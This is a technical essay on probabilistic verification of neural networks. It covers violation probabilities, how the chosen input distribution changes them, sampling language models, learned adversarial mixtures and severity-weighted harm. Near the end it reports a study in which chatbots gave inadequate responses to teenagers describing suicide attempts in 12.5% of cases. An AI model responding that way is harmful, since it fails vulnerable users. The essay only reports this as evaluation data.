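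Even when the network is continuous, s can be discontinuous if the tester sees only the network's label. The tester might set s to 1 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is right. In the example at c = 2, this s jumps from −1 to 1 at the corner, and the tester cannot detect the violation with any margin below 1. If the tester can see the scores, it can define s as the difference between them, and the margin theorem applies again.

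As an artificial example, let s be 1 at every point of the square whose coordinates are both rational, and −1 elsewhere. Only countably many points have rational coordinates, so the violation probability under a uniform distribution is zero. But every number stored in standard floating-point form is rational, so every input that a computer could supply would violate the property. Although no real network behaves like this, the example is a reason to consider which inputs a machine can represent.

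### Finite grids

A digital system has finitely many possible inputs. If E is a finite grid and p gives every grid point positive probability, the null-set problem does not arise, because any non-empty violation set contains at least one point of positive probability. Hence I[p, s] = 0 exactly when the property is UNSAT on the grid. The proof does not require continuity or a margin.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate on such a grid as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of allowed inputs. This is the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the grid. The paper assumes that the grid is as fine as the machine's number format allows, so for practical purposes it leaves out no inputs. In its worked example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 inputs.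 Of these, 8,951 violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. The paper's exact counting method first runs an ordinary verifier and, if the result is UNSAT, immediately reports a rate of 0%.

On the same grid, the corner in the two-input example at c = 2 is one of 10,201 equally likely points. The violation probability is therefore about 0.0001 instead of 0, which agrees with the SAT result.

For images, the smallest possible non-zero probability is far smaller. Consider an image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, in which each pixel may keep its brightness or move up to 25 steps in either direction on the usual 256-level scale. That is a perturbation of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it gives 51 levels per pixel, provided that no pixel is so dark or bright that the scale clips its range. There are 51⁷⁸⁴ allowed images, so a single violating image has a uniform probability of

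51⁻⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹³³⁹.

Many MNIST pixels are black and can only become brighter. Even if every pixel were black, each could still take 26 levels, and the smallest non-zero probability would be about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁹.

On the grid, the probability is zero exactly when the verifier returns UNSAT, but the next possible value is far too close to zero for random sampling to tell the two apart. The estimator that Webb and colleagues used on MNIST treated probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero. With 51 levels per pixel, around 10¹²³⁰ images could violate the property before the probability reached that cut-off.

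Exact counting avoids sampling, but it is at least as hard as verification because the count also answers the yes-or-no question. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) shows this relationship for binarized networks, a restricted type whose behaviour a logical formula can encode exactly. Standard verification checks whether the formula has any satisfying assignments, and quantitative verification counts them. The paper proves that this counting problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Marzari and colleagues prove the corresponding result for general networks.

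Allowing some error in the count does not necessarily make the problem easier than verification. A method guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true count would have to return zero when the count is zero and a positive number otherwise, so it would also determine whether the property holds.

A verdict on the grid also applies only to the grid. With both inputs restricted to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the largest sum is 1.8, so a limit of 1.9 gives UNSAT. On the full square the sum can exceed 1.9, so the verdict is SAT. Conversely, a verifier that treats pixel values as continuous may return a counterexample that no 8-bit image file can store. The relevant verdict depends on which inputs can reach the network after any resizing or other processing.

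### Models that sample their output

The networks discussed so far always return the same output for the same input. A language model normally adds randomness when it produces text. At each step it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token using those probabilities, and appends it to the text. It stops when it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

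We can still use the same definitions if we treat the random numbers used in these draws as part of the input x, because the prompt and the random numbers together determine the text. The property function can then be 1 if the property forbids the text, and −1 otherwise.

Language models usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since e to any finite power is positive, every token has positive probability at every step. The probability of a complete text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text within the length limit has positive probability after every prompt.

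If the property forbids even one such text, the violation probability can't be zero. The exact verdict is also SAT, because some sequence of random numbers produces the forbidden text. Training can make the violation rarer but can't remove it as long as the scores remain finite. For example, a forbidden 20-token answer has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ if each token has a probability of one in a million given the tokens before it. A useful requirement for such a model has to set a positive limit on the violation probability, not zero.

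The conclusion changes if the system excludes some tokens. It may always choose the highest-scoring token, sample only from the few highest-scoring ones, or block certain tokens. Rounding can also turn a very small probability into exactly zero. The model may then be unable to generate a forbidden text, so UNSAT becomes a possible result. If the system always chooses the highest-scoring token, the model is deterministic again. If prompts also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, which gives the finite-grid case with an enormous grid.

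### Zero under every distribution

Most of the difficulties above come from fixing one distribution in advance. They disappear if we consider all distributions on E, including a point mass, which always returns the same input. The largest violation probability over all of them is

max over p of I[p, s] = 1 if the property is SAT, and 0 if it is UNSAT.

The proof has two cases. If some allowed input x* violates the property, the point mass at x* has violation probability 1. If no allowed input violates it, every distribution on E has violation probability 0.

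A property is UNSAT exactly when its violation probability is zero under every distribution on E. In this sense, the classical notion is a special case of the probabilistic one. The equivalence requires neither continuity nor a closed E. Exact verification doesn't need an input distribution because UNSAT means the violation probability is zero under all of them, whereas a zero under one p applies only to that p.

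*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* contains essentially this result, stated in terms of robustness instead of violation probability and averaged over a dataset. Wang and colleagues define their measure as the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of permitted distributions. In practice, they approximate this measure by learning a harmful distribution from data. They prove that the measure is never below worst-case robustness, and that the two are equal if the set contains every distribution, including point masses.

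They also show that point masses are essential. If the set contains only continuous distributions, and adversarial perturbations exist but form a null set, their robustness measure is strictly higher than worst-case robustness. In the two-input example at c = 2, every distribution with a density gives the corner probability zero, so the largest violation probability among them is 0, while the point mass at the corner gives 1. At c = 1.99, a distribution with a density also reaches 1, because it can be uniform on the violating triangle.

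### A true property and a proof of it

"Verifiable" can mean that a property holds or that a particular tool can prove it holds. The first, UNSAT, depends on the network and its allowed inputs, while the second also depends on the tool. In the interval-bounds example, the property held, but bounding the whole input range at once could not prove it.

Webb and colleagues encountered the same distinction when they compared their estimates with Wong and Kolter's certificates. The certificates miss some robust images, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on the share that are robust. If the estimates are accurate, the share of images with a violation probability below the cut-off is an upper bound, because it includes every robust image and possibly some with very rare violations.

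They claim that lowering the cut-off towards zero makes their upper bound arbitrarily tight. Strictly, the bound would approach the share of images whose violation probability is exactly zero. With uniform perturbations and continuous scores, this share can exceed the share of robust images only if some scores tie exactly, so the claim holds in practice.

A verifier can also report that a property holds when it does not. To catch this error, *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants counterexamples in networks. For a chosen image, it picks a perturbed version within the allowed range and a wrong label. It aims to make the network give the perturbed image that label while keeping the image hard to find for the adversarial attacks that many verifiers try first. If this succeeds, the instance is SAT by construction, so any tool that returns UNSAT has made an error. If the wrong label also scores strictly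 higher than every other label at the planted point, the neighbourhood argument applies, and the violation probability is positive under any distribution with full support, however hard the violation is to find.

Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a property is violated. They prove that their algorithm always reaches a verdict under certain assumptions, one of which is that the statement to be proved does not hold with exact equality. A probability can't be negative, so "the violation probability is at most zero" holds with equality whenever it is true, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Their general remedy is to make the requirement slightly stricter, but here that would require a probability below zero.

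If s stays below zero by some margin on a bounded E, branch and bound can still rule out violations in every piece after finitely many splits, and the upper bound on the probability then reaches exactly zero. The bound never reaches zero at c = 2 in the two-input example, with ties counted as violations, because each round of halving both sides leaves one undecided square at the corner. After k rounds that square has probability 4⁻ᵏ, so the bound keeps approaching zero, while a single run of the network at (1, 1) proves SAT.

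## How the choice of input distribution sets the number

Two reasonable choices of the input distribution p can give the same network very different violation probabilities. The support of p determines which violations can count, and its density determines how much weight each one gets.

### One network under three densities

Even when p has full support, its density has a large effect. In the two-input example, the output x₁ + x₂ must stay below c on the unit square, and a uniform p gives a violation probability of 0.005 at c = 1.9. Now suppose that large inputs are more common, with density 4x₁x₂. Writing a for 2 − c, the length of the violating triangle's shorter sides, and integrating the density over the triangle gives

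I = 2a² − (4/3)a³ + a⁴/6,

which is about 0.0187 at c = 1.9. If small inputs are more common instead, with density 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the integral is a⁴/6, or about 0.000017.

| Limit c | Uniform | Density 4x₁x₂ | Density 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.344 | 0.0104 | 33 |
| 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.0187 | 0.000017 | 1,100 |
| 1.99 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0000000017 | 119,000 |

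The exact verdict is SAT in every row, and all nine probabilities are positive. The disagreement grows as violations become rarer, because near the violating corner one density approaches 4 and the other approaches 0.

The density can also change which of two networks looks safer. Suppose a second network violates its property only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.2, near the opposite corner. Under the uniform distribution, its violation probability is 0.02, four times that of the first network at c = 1.9. Under the density 4x₁x₂, its violation probability is 0.00027, about a seventieth of the first network's.

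If the density of p is never more than M times the uniform density, the violation probability under p is at most M times its value under the uniform distribution. For the density 4x₁x₂, M is 4, so the violation probability at c = 1.9 is at most 0.02. But M grows quickly with the number of inputs. Confining every input to half of its range doubles the density once per input, so M is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

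### The usual choices and what they imply

For image classifiers, a common choice is to draw uniformly from all perturbations of size at most ε, as Webb and colleagues do in their MNIST example. This makes small perturbations extremely rare, even though it sounds neutral. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so only about one in 10²³⁶ perturbations of an MNIST image lies within half the radius. When ε limits each pixel separately, the "ball" is a cube, and a perturbation counts as large if even one pixel changes a lot, although the average pixel moves by only half of ε.

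Uniform noise also changes each pixel independently, so increases and decreases in brightness largely cancel when added together. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the sum of all 784 changes. That sum is typically around 16ε under uniform noise, whereas brightening the whole image by ε/2 shifts it by 392ε. Cameras often produce brightness changes like this, but uniform noise gives almost no probability to anything close to them.

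Gaussian noise is the standard model of random sensor error. Small changes to a pixel are more likely than large ones, and the standard deviation σ sets their scale. When the noise is independent across 784 pixels, however, the perturbation's Euclidean length is nearly always close to 28σ.

The width of the noise may matter more than its shape. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 test accuracy under uniform noise of two widths. The widths are in rescaled units, where 0.157 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

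| Training | Accuracy, noise up to 0.157 | Accuracy, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| With noise up to 0.157 | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| With noise up to 0.5 | 88.1% | 89.9% |

The ranking of the two noise-trained networks reverses between the columns, as it did for the two hypothetical networks above. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that p need not accurately model the noise in use. They recommend choosing a p that covers every perturbation of concern, such as a heavy-tailed distribution if large perturbations are a worry. In support of this, they found that an MNIST network trained on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise also did reasonably well under uniform noise. That is a good reason not to worry too much about p in training, but a number measured under one p may not hold under another, as the first row of the table shows.

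Other changes, such as rotation and translation, are difficult to describe as pixel noise. Zhao lists two methods that estimate robustness to these semantic changes. For rotation, the random quantity is an angle, perhaps uniform between −10 and 10 degrees, and each angle determines one image. The rotated versions of a picture form a curve in pixel space, and this curve has probability zero under uniform or Gaussian pixel noise. A network could therefore be almost perfectly robust to pixel noise and still fail on half of all small rotations.

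The choice with the strongest claim to measure actual risk is the operational profile, a term from software reliability engineering for the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, put it in place of p and call the resulting integral the probability of misclassification per input. They divide the input space into small cells, each with one correct label, and compute

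λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that an input in that cell is misclassified. Each λᵢ is a violation probability whose input distribution is the operational profile restricted to cell i.

The weights given to the cells affect λ as much as the network does. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has three large cells and works in daylight 90% of the time, at night 9% and in fog 1%, with misclassification probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. Then λ = 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0038, and fog accounts for more than half of it. A test set with equally many images of each kind would give 0.070, about 18 times as much. This is a realistic mistake, since Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data.

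Their demonstration shows how much data the method needs. On a toy problem with two inputs, they used 62,500 cells and estimated the weights by smoothing the data points into a density, which assumes that the data came from the operational profile. Cells without data had no known label, so they labelled each one by a vote among the network's own predictions. This vote cannot reveal an error if the network is wrong throughout the cell. With the same 250 divisions per input, an MNIST image would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells, and the paper acknowledges that scaling is a problem.

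### One input, the average, and pairs of inputs

Papers also differ on where they centre the distribution. The local version perturbs one chosen image, and its value applies only to that image. Wang and colleagues average over images, which requires two distributions, one for images and one for perturbations. They observe that a small group of fragile images usually dominates this average.

Mangal and colleagues use a single distribution D and draw two inputs from it, x and x′. Their requirement is

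P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

When two random inputs lie within δ of each other, their outputs must nearly always differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. This requirement limits how steeply the output changes, and violating it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a label to change.

It also gives unusual situations less weight than an average would. Both members of a close pair must come from the same neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood's weight depends on the square of its density. If 90% of inputs are spread evenly over one region and 10% over another of equal volume, the second region supplies only about 1.2% of the close pairs. This is a drawback for a safety assessment, since the network may well fail in the rare situations.

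### When nobody knows the true distribution

All of these versions are open to the objection that the assessor rarely knows the true distribution. Mangal and colleagues expect this to be common and suggest using a standard distribution instead, which they say still yields useful information. The result is useful for comparing networks under stated conditions, but as an estimate of risk it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as in the two-input example. Recorded data only partly solve this problem, because rare violations tend to occur where there are few recordings.

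A different team, Wang and colleagues, proposed an answer in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They point out that uniform and Gaussian noise were only ever illustrations, and that earlier work left it to the assessor to justify a distribution for each application. Instead of fixing one distribution, their measure takes the least favourable member of an admissible set 𝒫:

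non-parametric robustness = the minimum over p in 𝒫 of (1 − I[p, s]).

Strictly, this is an infimum, since the set may contain no single worst member. For any fixed p in 𝒫, the paper proves that

worst-case robustness ≤ non-parametric robustness ≤ robustness under p.

The first inequality follows from the earlier result that an UNSAT property has violation probability 0 under every distribution, and it becomes an equality if 𝒫 contains every distribution. The second holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members.

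The two-input example at c = 1.9 shows what happens between these extremes. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution whose density is at most M times the uniform density. The worst distribution in 𝒫 puts the most probability on the violating triangle, which has area 0.005, so the robustness is 1 − 0.005M until it reaches zero at M = 200.

| Largest density allowed, M | Non-parametric robustness |
|---|---|
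| 1 (uniform only) | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 200 or more | 0, equal to worst-case robustness |

So the method still requires a judgement about which inputs are likely. The assessor has to defend a set of distributions, which is easier than defending a single one, but the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.995.

### Learning an unfavourable distribution

Searching all distributions is impossible, so Wang and colleagues search only Gaussian mixtures. Sampling from a mixture means picking one of K Gaussian distributions at random, according to a set of weights, and then drawing from it. Each Gaussian has its own centre and spread, so a mixture can represent several distinct kinds of disturbance.

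A small neural network sets the weights, centres and spreads of the Gaussians in the mixture. It may use features of the image, its correct label, both or neither. Describing how all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image vary together would take a table of over nine million entries per Gaussian, so the mixture is defined in 128 or 256 dimensions. An up-sampling step then smoothly enlarges each draw to the image's size, and a squashing function keeps every pixel change within the limit γ.

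Training keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the mixture to reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Choosing one of the K Gaussians at random gives no useful gradient, so training uses a weighted blend of all K instead, and the weight gradually concentrates on one. After 50 passes through the training images, the evaluation draws new perturbations for test images that the classifier labeled correctly before perturbation. The estimate is the share of draws that leave the label correct.

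The main results are for γ = 16/255 and K = 7, with a mixture that uses both the image and the label. Each cell below gives the percentage robustness under the learned mixture, then under uniform noise.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 76.29 / 97.21 | 58.65 / 91.48 | 53.20 / 95.17 |
| ResNet50 | 86.84 / 94.94 | 58.93 / 86.78 | 64.46 / 95.19 |
| WideResNet50 | 81.32 / 96.25 | 58.88 / 88.24 | 59.88 / 96.19 |
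| VGG16 | 74.53 / 93.36 | 52.13 / 83.48 | 59.01 / 95.70 |

Violations are between 2.6 and 10.5 times as common under the learned mixture as under uniform noise. Robustness estimates under Gaussian noise are a few points lower than under uniform noise, but still well above those under the mixture in every case. Accuracy under AutoAttack is at most 0.02% throughout, so the estimates fall in the order that the theory predicts. These results are good evidence that uniform noise is a lenient test.

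### Is the learned value a guaranteed bound?

A safety case needs a violation probability that no admissible distribution exceeds, and a learned mixture may not provide one. The mixture is only one admissible distribution, so its violation probability may be lower than the largest. According to an appendix to the paper, a finite mixture is in general less conservative than the ideal minimum. The appendix bounds the gap by how closely mixtures can approximate every admissible distribution. If 𝒫 includes point masses, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Training may also miss the worst mixture in the family, because the convergence theorem only shows that the gradient becomes small.

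The gap is large in the paper's experiments. The next table gives the estimated robustness of one network, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with γ = 16/255 and K = 7 throughout.

| What the mixture may use | With a trained up-sampling step | Directly on the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% | 52.73% |
| Label | 64.88% | 36.92% |
| Image | 84.17% | 69.00% |
| Both | 76.27% | 51.76% |

Distributions that may depend on both image and label include those that depend only on the label, so the last row should contain the lowest values, but the label-only mixture is lower in both columns. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate. Working directly on the pixels lowers the estimate to 36.92%, less than half the 76% in the main results. Wang and colleagues left that variant out of their main experiments because its training was unstable and required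 a lot of computation, and it would not extend to larger images.

The robustness estimate also depends on which network supplies the mixture's image features. ResNet50 appears to be the most robust classifier on CIFAR-10, at about 87%, when the mixture uses ResNet50's own features. With ResNet18's features, the estimate for ResNet50 drops to 80.12%, so much of its apparent lead comes from a weaker search when the mixture uses its own features.

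Mild motion blur also lowered accuracy below the supposedly conservative estimate from the learned mixture in seven of the twelve pairs of classifier and dataset. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 33.78% under blur and 53.20% under the mixture. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255. But an assessor who chose the admissible set with small pixel changes in mind would have missed a common disturbance.

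The learned value is best read as the result of a stronger test than uniform noise. A low value means the procedure has found a distribution under which the network often fails, but a high value may only mean that the search was poor.

### From the network to failures per demand

A safety target such as a probability of failure per demand applies to the whole system, not to the network alone. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive a requirement on the network from such a target in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They first search systematically for ways the system could cause harm, then use fault trees to record the combinations of component failures that lead to each harm.

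Consider a hypothetical emergency-stop function that fails if the brakes fail, or if a classifier and a backup sensor both miss an obstacle. Suppose the brakes fail once in 100,000 demands and the backup misses 1% of the obstacles that the classifier misses. If I is the probability that the classifier misses the obstacle, then

probability of failure per demand ≈ 0.01 × I + 0.00001.

A target of 0.0001 failures per demand then requires I to be at most 0.009. If the classifier had the violation probabilities of the two-input example at c = 1.9, it would meet the target under the uniform distribution (0.00006 failures per demand) but miss it under the density 4x₁x₂ (about 0.0002).

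The calculation is valid only if its terms match the real system. According to Zhao, the input distribution must match the operational profile, the definition of a violation must match an actual system failure, and the size of the perturbations must match the system's specification. A system that runs continuously needs a failure rate per hour rather than a probability.

One demand may also involve many inputs. If a camera takes three frames of an obstacle and the classifier misreads each with probability 0.01, the chance that it misreads all three is one in a million if the errors are independent, but could be close to 0.01 if the same fog causes them all. Zhao and colleagues' basic model assumes independent inputs, and they say that applications such as traffic-sign detection need a redefined measure. Fog may also blind the backup sensor, so its failures may not be independent of the classifier's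 errors.

Finally, the claim has to include the uncertainty about the input distribution. Zhao and colleagues do this by assigning a variance to each cell's weight and to its misclassification probability. In the traffic-sign example, suppose the 1% share of fog has a standard error of half a percentage point, and the misclassification probability of 0.2 in fog has a standard error of 0.05. By their formula, the uncertainty about how often fog occurs adds four times as much variance as the uncertainty about how often the network misclassifies signs in fog. Even if the other figures were exact, the 95% upper limit on λ would rise from 0.0038 to about 0.0057. Their formula treats the weights as independent, which cannot be strictly true because they add up to 1.

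Dong and colleagues have tried the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle, but Zhao still describes how to do this step rigorously as an open research question.

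## Using the input distribution to reflect the severity of violations

An operational profile weights each input by how often it occurs. The definition of I[p, s] doesn't require p to describe frequencies, so the input distribution can also reflect how much harm a violation would do. Webb and colleagues note in half a sentence that the input model could reflect that certain violations might be more damaging than others, but they don't develop the idea. The derivation and the pedestrian example below do not come from their paper or any other cited source.

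### Expected harm as a violation probability

Let q be the distribution of inputs in operation, and let the severity weight w(x) be a non-negative number giving the harm of a violation at input x. If the average weight E_q[w] is positive and finite, we can define a new input distribution

p_w(x) = w(x) q(x) / E_q[w].

Dividing by E_q[w] makes the density integrate to 1. Putting p_w into the definition of the violation probability gives

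I[p_w, s] = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} w(x) q(x) dx / E_q[w] = E_q[w · 1{s ≥ 0}] / E_q[w].

The numerator is the expected harm per input, since each input contributes its weight if it violates the property and nothing otherwise. The denominator depends on q and w but not on the network, so ranking networks by I[p_w, s] gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves I[p_w, s] unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

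Comparing the result with the ordinary violation probability, when that isn't zero, gives a useful identity:

I[p_w, s] / I[q, s] = average weight of violating inputs / average weight of all inputs.

Weighting therefore raises the number only if violations are concentrated on the more harmful inputs.

### Two networks and a pedestrian

Suppose 1% of the scenes that a car's network classifies contain pedestrians. A violation has weight 100 in those scenes and weight 1 in all others. The average weight is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, so pedestrian scenes make up just over half of the draws from the weighted distribution p_w.

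| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in pedestrian scenes | 2% | 0.1% |
| Violations in other scenes | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Violation probability under q | 0.119% | 0.199% |
| Violation probability under p_w | 1.055% | 0.150% |
| Expected harm per million scenes | 20,990 | 2,980 |

Network A violates the property less often, but network B does about a seventh of the harm.

The conclusion does not depend much on the choice of 100. If a violation in a pedestrian scene has weight W and any other violation has weight 1, the expected harm per million scenes is 200W + 990 for A and 10W + 1,980 for B. B therefore has the lower expected harm whenever W is above about 5.2.

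To sample from p_w, a tester can draw scenes from q, keep every one with a pedestrian, and keep one in a hundred of the rest at random. Any method for estimating I[p, s] then works unchanged, which is the main practical reason for putting severity into the distribution.

### What the weights must satisfy

The tester has to know the weight of every test input, but may not be able to determine it from the input alone. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), a safety metric for the perception systems of self-driving cars, estimates a pedestrian's injuries with a model fitted to accident data. The model calculates the probability of death by applying a logistic function to −8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A, where V is the car's speed and A is the pedestrian's age. At a speed of 50, apparently in km/h, this gives about 3% for a 30-year-old and 19% for a 70-year-old. A camera image doesn't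 show the car's speed and doesn't reliably show the pedestrian's age, so the tester has to get the weight from records or a simulator.

If the harm at an input is uncertain, w(x) can be its average, which is the probability that a violation there leads to harm times the average severity when it does. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, makes a similar split:

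expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity given both.

All three factors refer to a configured system, meaning the model together with its tools, safeguards and setting. In the comparison above, if network A came with an emergency brake that caught most missed pedestrians and network B did not, the two would need different weights. Their denominators would then differ, and only the expected harms would be comparable. Srivastava also points out that a system can do harm without any technical failure, for example through misuse, and no weighting of violations will capture that harm.

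A further restriction is that w(x) cannot depend on which wrong output the network gives. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is probably less dangerous than not detecting anyone, yet both count as violations at the same input. The solution is to use several properties s₁, s₂, … with separate weights w₁, w₂, … and add up the harm:

total expected harm = E_q[w₁] × I[p_w₁, s₁] + E_q[w₂] × I[p_w₂, s₂] + …

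The sum must include the constants E_q[wₖ] again because they differ between properties. The kinds of violation must also not overlap, or the sum counts some harm twice. Suppose that of A's 200 pedestrian violations per million scenes, 10 are complete misses with weight 100 and 190 are confusions with cyclists, with weight 5. A's expected harm then falls from 20,990 to 1,000 + 950 + 990 = 2,940. If all of B's pedestrian violations are complete misses, its expected harm stays at 2,980, so A is now very slightly better than B.

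*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests to language models, makes its harm score depend directly on the output. It rates the severity of each request from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores the severity multiplied by a factor between 1/4 and 1, which depends on how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A vague answer to a request of severity 5 can score 1.25, less than the 2 points for a complete answer to a request of severity 2. Weighting by the request alone would rank the vague answer as more harmful.

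Leaving out a relevant property can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a system to predict when a robot is about to fail, using weights that rise when the robot is moving fast, obstacles are close or its sensors are degraded. Compared with fixed weights, this cut the cost of missed failures almost fourfold, from 313 to 82, but that measure ignores false alarms, and much of the gain came from raising more alarms. At equal false-alarm rates, the scores for detecting high-severity events were almost the same, at 0.986 and 0.984.

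### A weighted probability is no longer a frequency

Network A fails on 0.119% of scenes, but its weighted probability of failure is 1.055%, so a limit on failures per demand shouldn't be applied to the weighted probability. Suppose the limit is 0.2%. Network A meets it, even though its weighted probability is more than five times the limit. A third network that never fails in pedestrian scenes but fails in 0.3% of the others has an actual failure rate of 0.297%, which exceeds the limit, even though its weighted probability is only 0.149%. A limit on expected harm can be applied to the weighted probability once we divide the limit by E_q[w].

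The same division makes weighted probabilities misleading when the surroundings change. If network B is moved to a city where 5% of scenes contain pedestrians, E_q[w] rises from 1.99 to 5.95. B's weighted probability falls from 0.150% to 0.116%, even though its expected harm per scene more than doubles. Anyone who publishes a weighted probability should therefore also report E_q[w].

Totals over a whole population raise a related problem, because they also depend on how many people use each system. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental-health scenarios. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for gpt-5.6-sol, but the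 study assumes that the OpenAI platform has nearly 20 times the share of users. By the study's formula, the potential harm per conversation is therefore about 30% lower for gpt-5.6-sol. The total is useful for deciding where to intervene first, but it doesn't show which model is safer.

If w is positive at every allowed input, a weighted probability of zero means the same as an unweighted one. In that case p_w and q have the same null sets, and p_w has full support whenever q does, so the earlier results on verification also apply to p_w. If some inputs have weight zero, violations at those inputs don't count. For instance, if empty roads have weight zero, a network could misread every empty road and still have a weighted violation probability of zero.

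### Where the weights come from

Severity weighting is still uncommon in evaluations of AI systems. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

The medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Its designers searched a grid of multipliers for values that kept the ranking of models stable. This is a sensible precaution against arbitrary results, but not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the pedestrian example, the ranking is stable for every weight from 1 to 5, then reverses and is stable again for every weight from 6 upwards.

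Severity weights don't always make much difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about construction rules. The paper weights errors by 3 for life-safety questions, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. Over 97 runs, the weighted error rate exceeded the unweighted one by only 0.005 on average, and for 87 of the 95 runs with raw records, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, when they could have changed it by about 17%. By the identity above, the effect was small because the errors were only slightly concentrated on the questions with large weights.

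The case for weighting is stronger in driving, because a single missed object can matter more than everything else in the scene. Gamerdinger and colleagues weight each missed object by how critical it is to detect, multiplied by the severity of a potential collision. In one of their scenarios, a car approaches an intersection without detecting the vehicle that is about to hit it. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while their object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

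Across 159 accident scenarios, the mean F1 score was 0.974 and the mean object safety score was 0.697. The errors came from statistical sensor models, so these results describe the metric rather than any real detector. The safety score applies an extra factor of 16 to the worst miss and 4 to the second worst, so it isn't an expected harm. Gamerdinger and colleagues acknowledge that safety and ordinary performance scores agree in most scenarios.

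### Reporting frequency and harm separately

An assessor can also publish the violation probability for each kind of scene instead of choosing weights. Readers can then apply their own, as the break-even calculation did for networks A and B. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) argues for this approach in tests of AI systems that judge whether other systems behave safely. How much each kind of failure matters depends on the application, and reporting the components separately lets readers reweight them without rerunning the tests. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) also separates serious from minor accidents when it models the effect of perception failures.

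Srivastava goes further and refuses to form any composite score, partly because some harms can't be given a defensible weight. This avoids false precision, but anyone choosing between A and B must still decide whether a violation in a pedestrian scene is more than 5.2 times as bad as another violation. The choice needs no weights only if one network is at least as good as the other in every category.

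Another option is to report both the violation probability and the average harm per violation, whose product is the expected harm. The average is about 17.6 for A and 1.5 for B. The average is a poor score by itself because it can rise when a network improves. For example, if engineers fixed all of A's violations in scenes without pedestrians, its average harm per violation would rise to 100.

### Conditional value-at-risk

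Expected harm treats one violation of weight 100 and a hundred violations of weight 1 as equally bad. An assessor who considers the first worse can use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), applied to harm instead of to s. Let L = w(X) · 1{s(X) ≥ 0} be the harm from a random input X drawn from q. The value-at-risk at level α, written VaR_α(L), is the smallest level that L exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is the average of L over the worst fraction α of draws. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula for it that also works when L takes only a few values:

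CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

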